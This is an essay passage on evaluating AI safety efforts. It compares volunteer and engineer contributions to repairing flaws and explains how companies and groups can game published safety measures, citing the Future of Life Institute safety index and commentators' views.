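| Volunteers | Engineers | Flaws reported | Flaws repaired | Gain from one more engineer | Gain from ten more volunteers |
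|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 200 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 15 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 20 |

With five engineers, more volunteers only lengthen the queue, and with 15, another engineer has nothing to repair. Both groups are still needed, because none of these flaws would be repaired if either group were missing. A ranking based on one row would mislead a funder whose situation matches the other row.

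Real groups overlap more than this, since labs also find flaws themselves and volunteers can repair open software. When both do the same task, such as writing a test for the same dangerous ability, it is reasonable to compare their costs and results. It makes less sense to compare a group that reports flaws with one that repairs them, or a student group that trains researchers with the lab that later hires them.

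### How people game a published measure

People who know how they will be measured can raise their scores without improving their work. If the four companies that Glass.ai searched gave safety titles to 100 people who check product quality, their share of safety staff would rise from 3.4 to 4.3 percent without anyone's work changing. A volunteer group could raise its sign-ups by advertising more widely, or its report count by splitting one report into five.

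Ren and colleagues describe similar incentives in research. Companies can present gains in ability as gains in safety by choosing benchmarks that reward both, and researchers may describe ordinary AI work as safety work to win grants. Papers by well-known safety researchers may also count as safety research, whatever the papers are about.

Reports that regulators require can have the same weakness. Mowshowitz thinks it would be hard to specify a risk report that a company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another that he regards as the real one.

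Companies can also get credit for promises, which take little effort to make. Four companies in the safety index had no published safety framework, but the experts gave them credit in that area for signing general commitments. One expert dismissed those commitments as generic.

The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition to track companies over time, but reusing them also lets companies prepare for them. Its experts choose their own weights, so a company can't work out exactly which improvement will raise its grade. But two experts can grade the same evidence differently, and a company's score can change because a new expert joined the panel, as one did in July.
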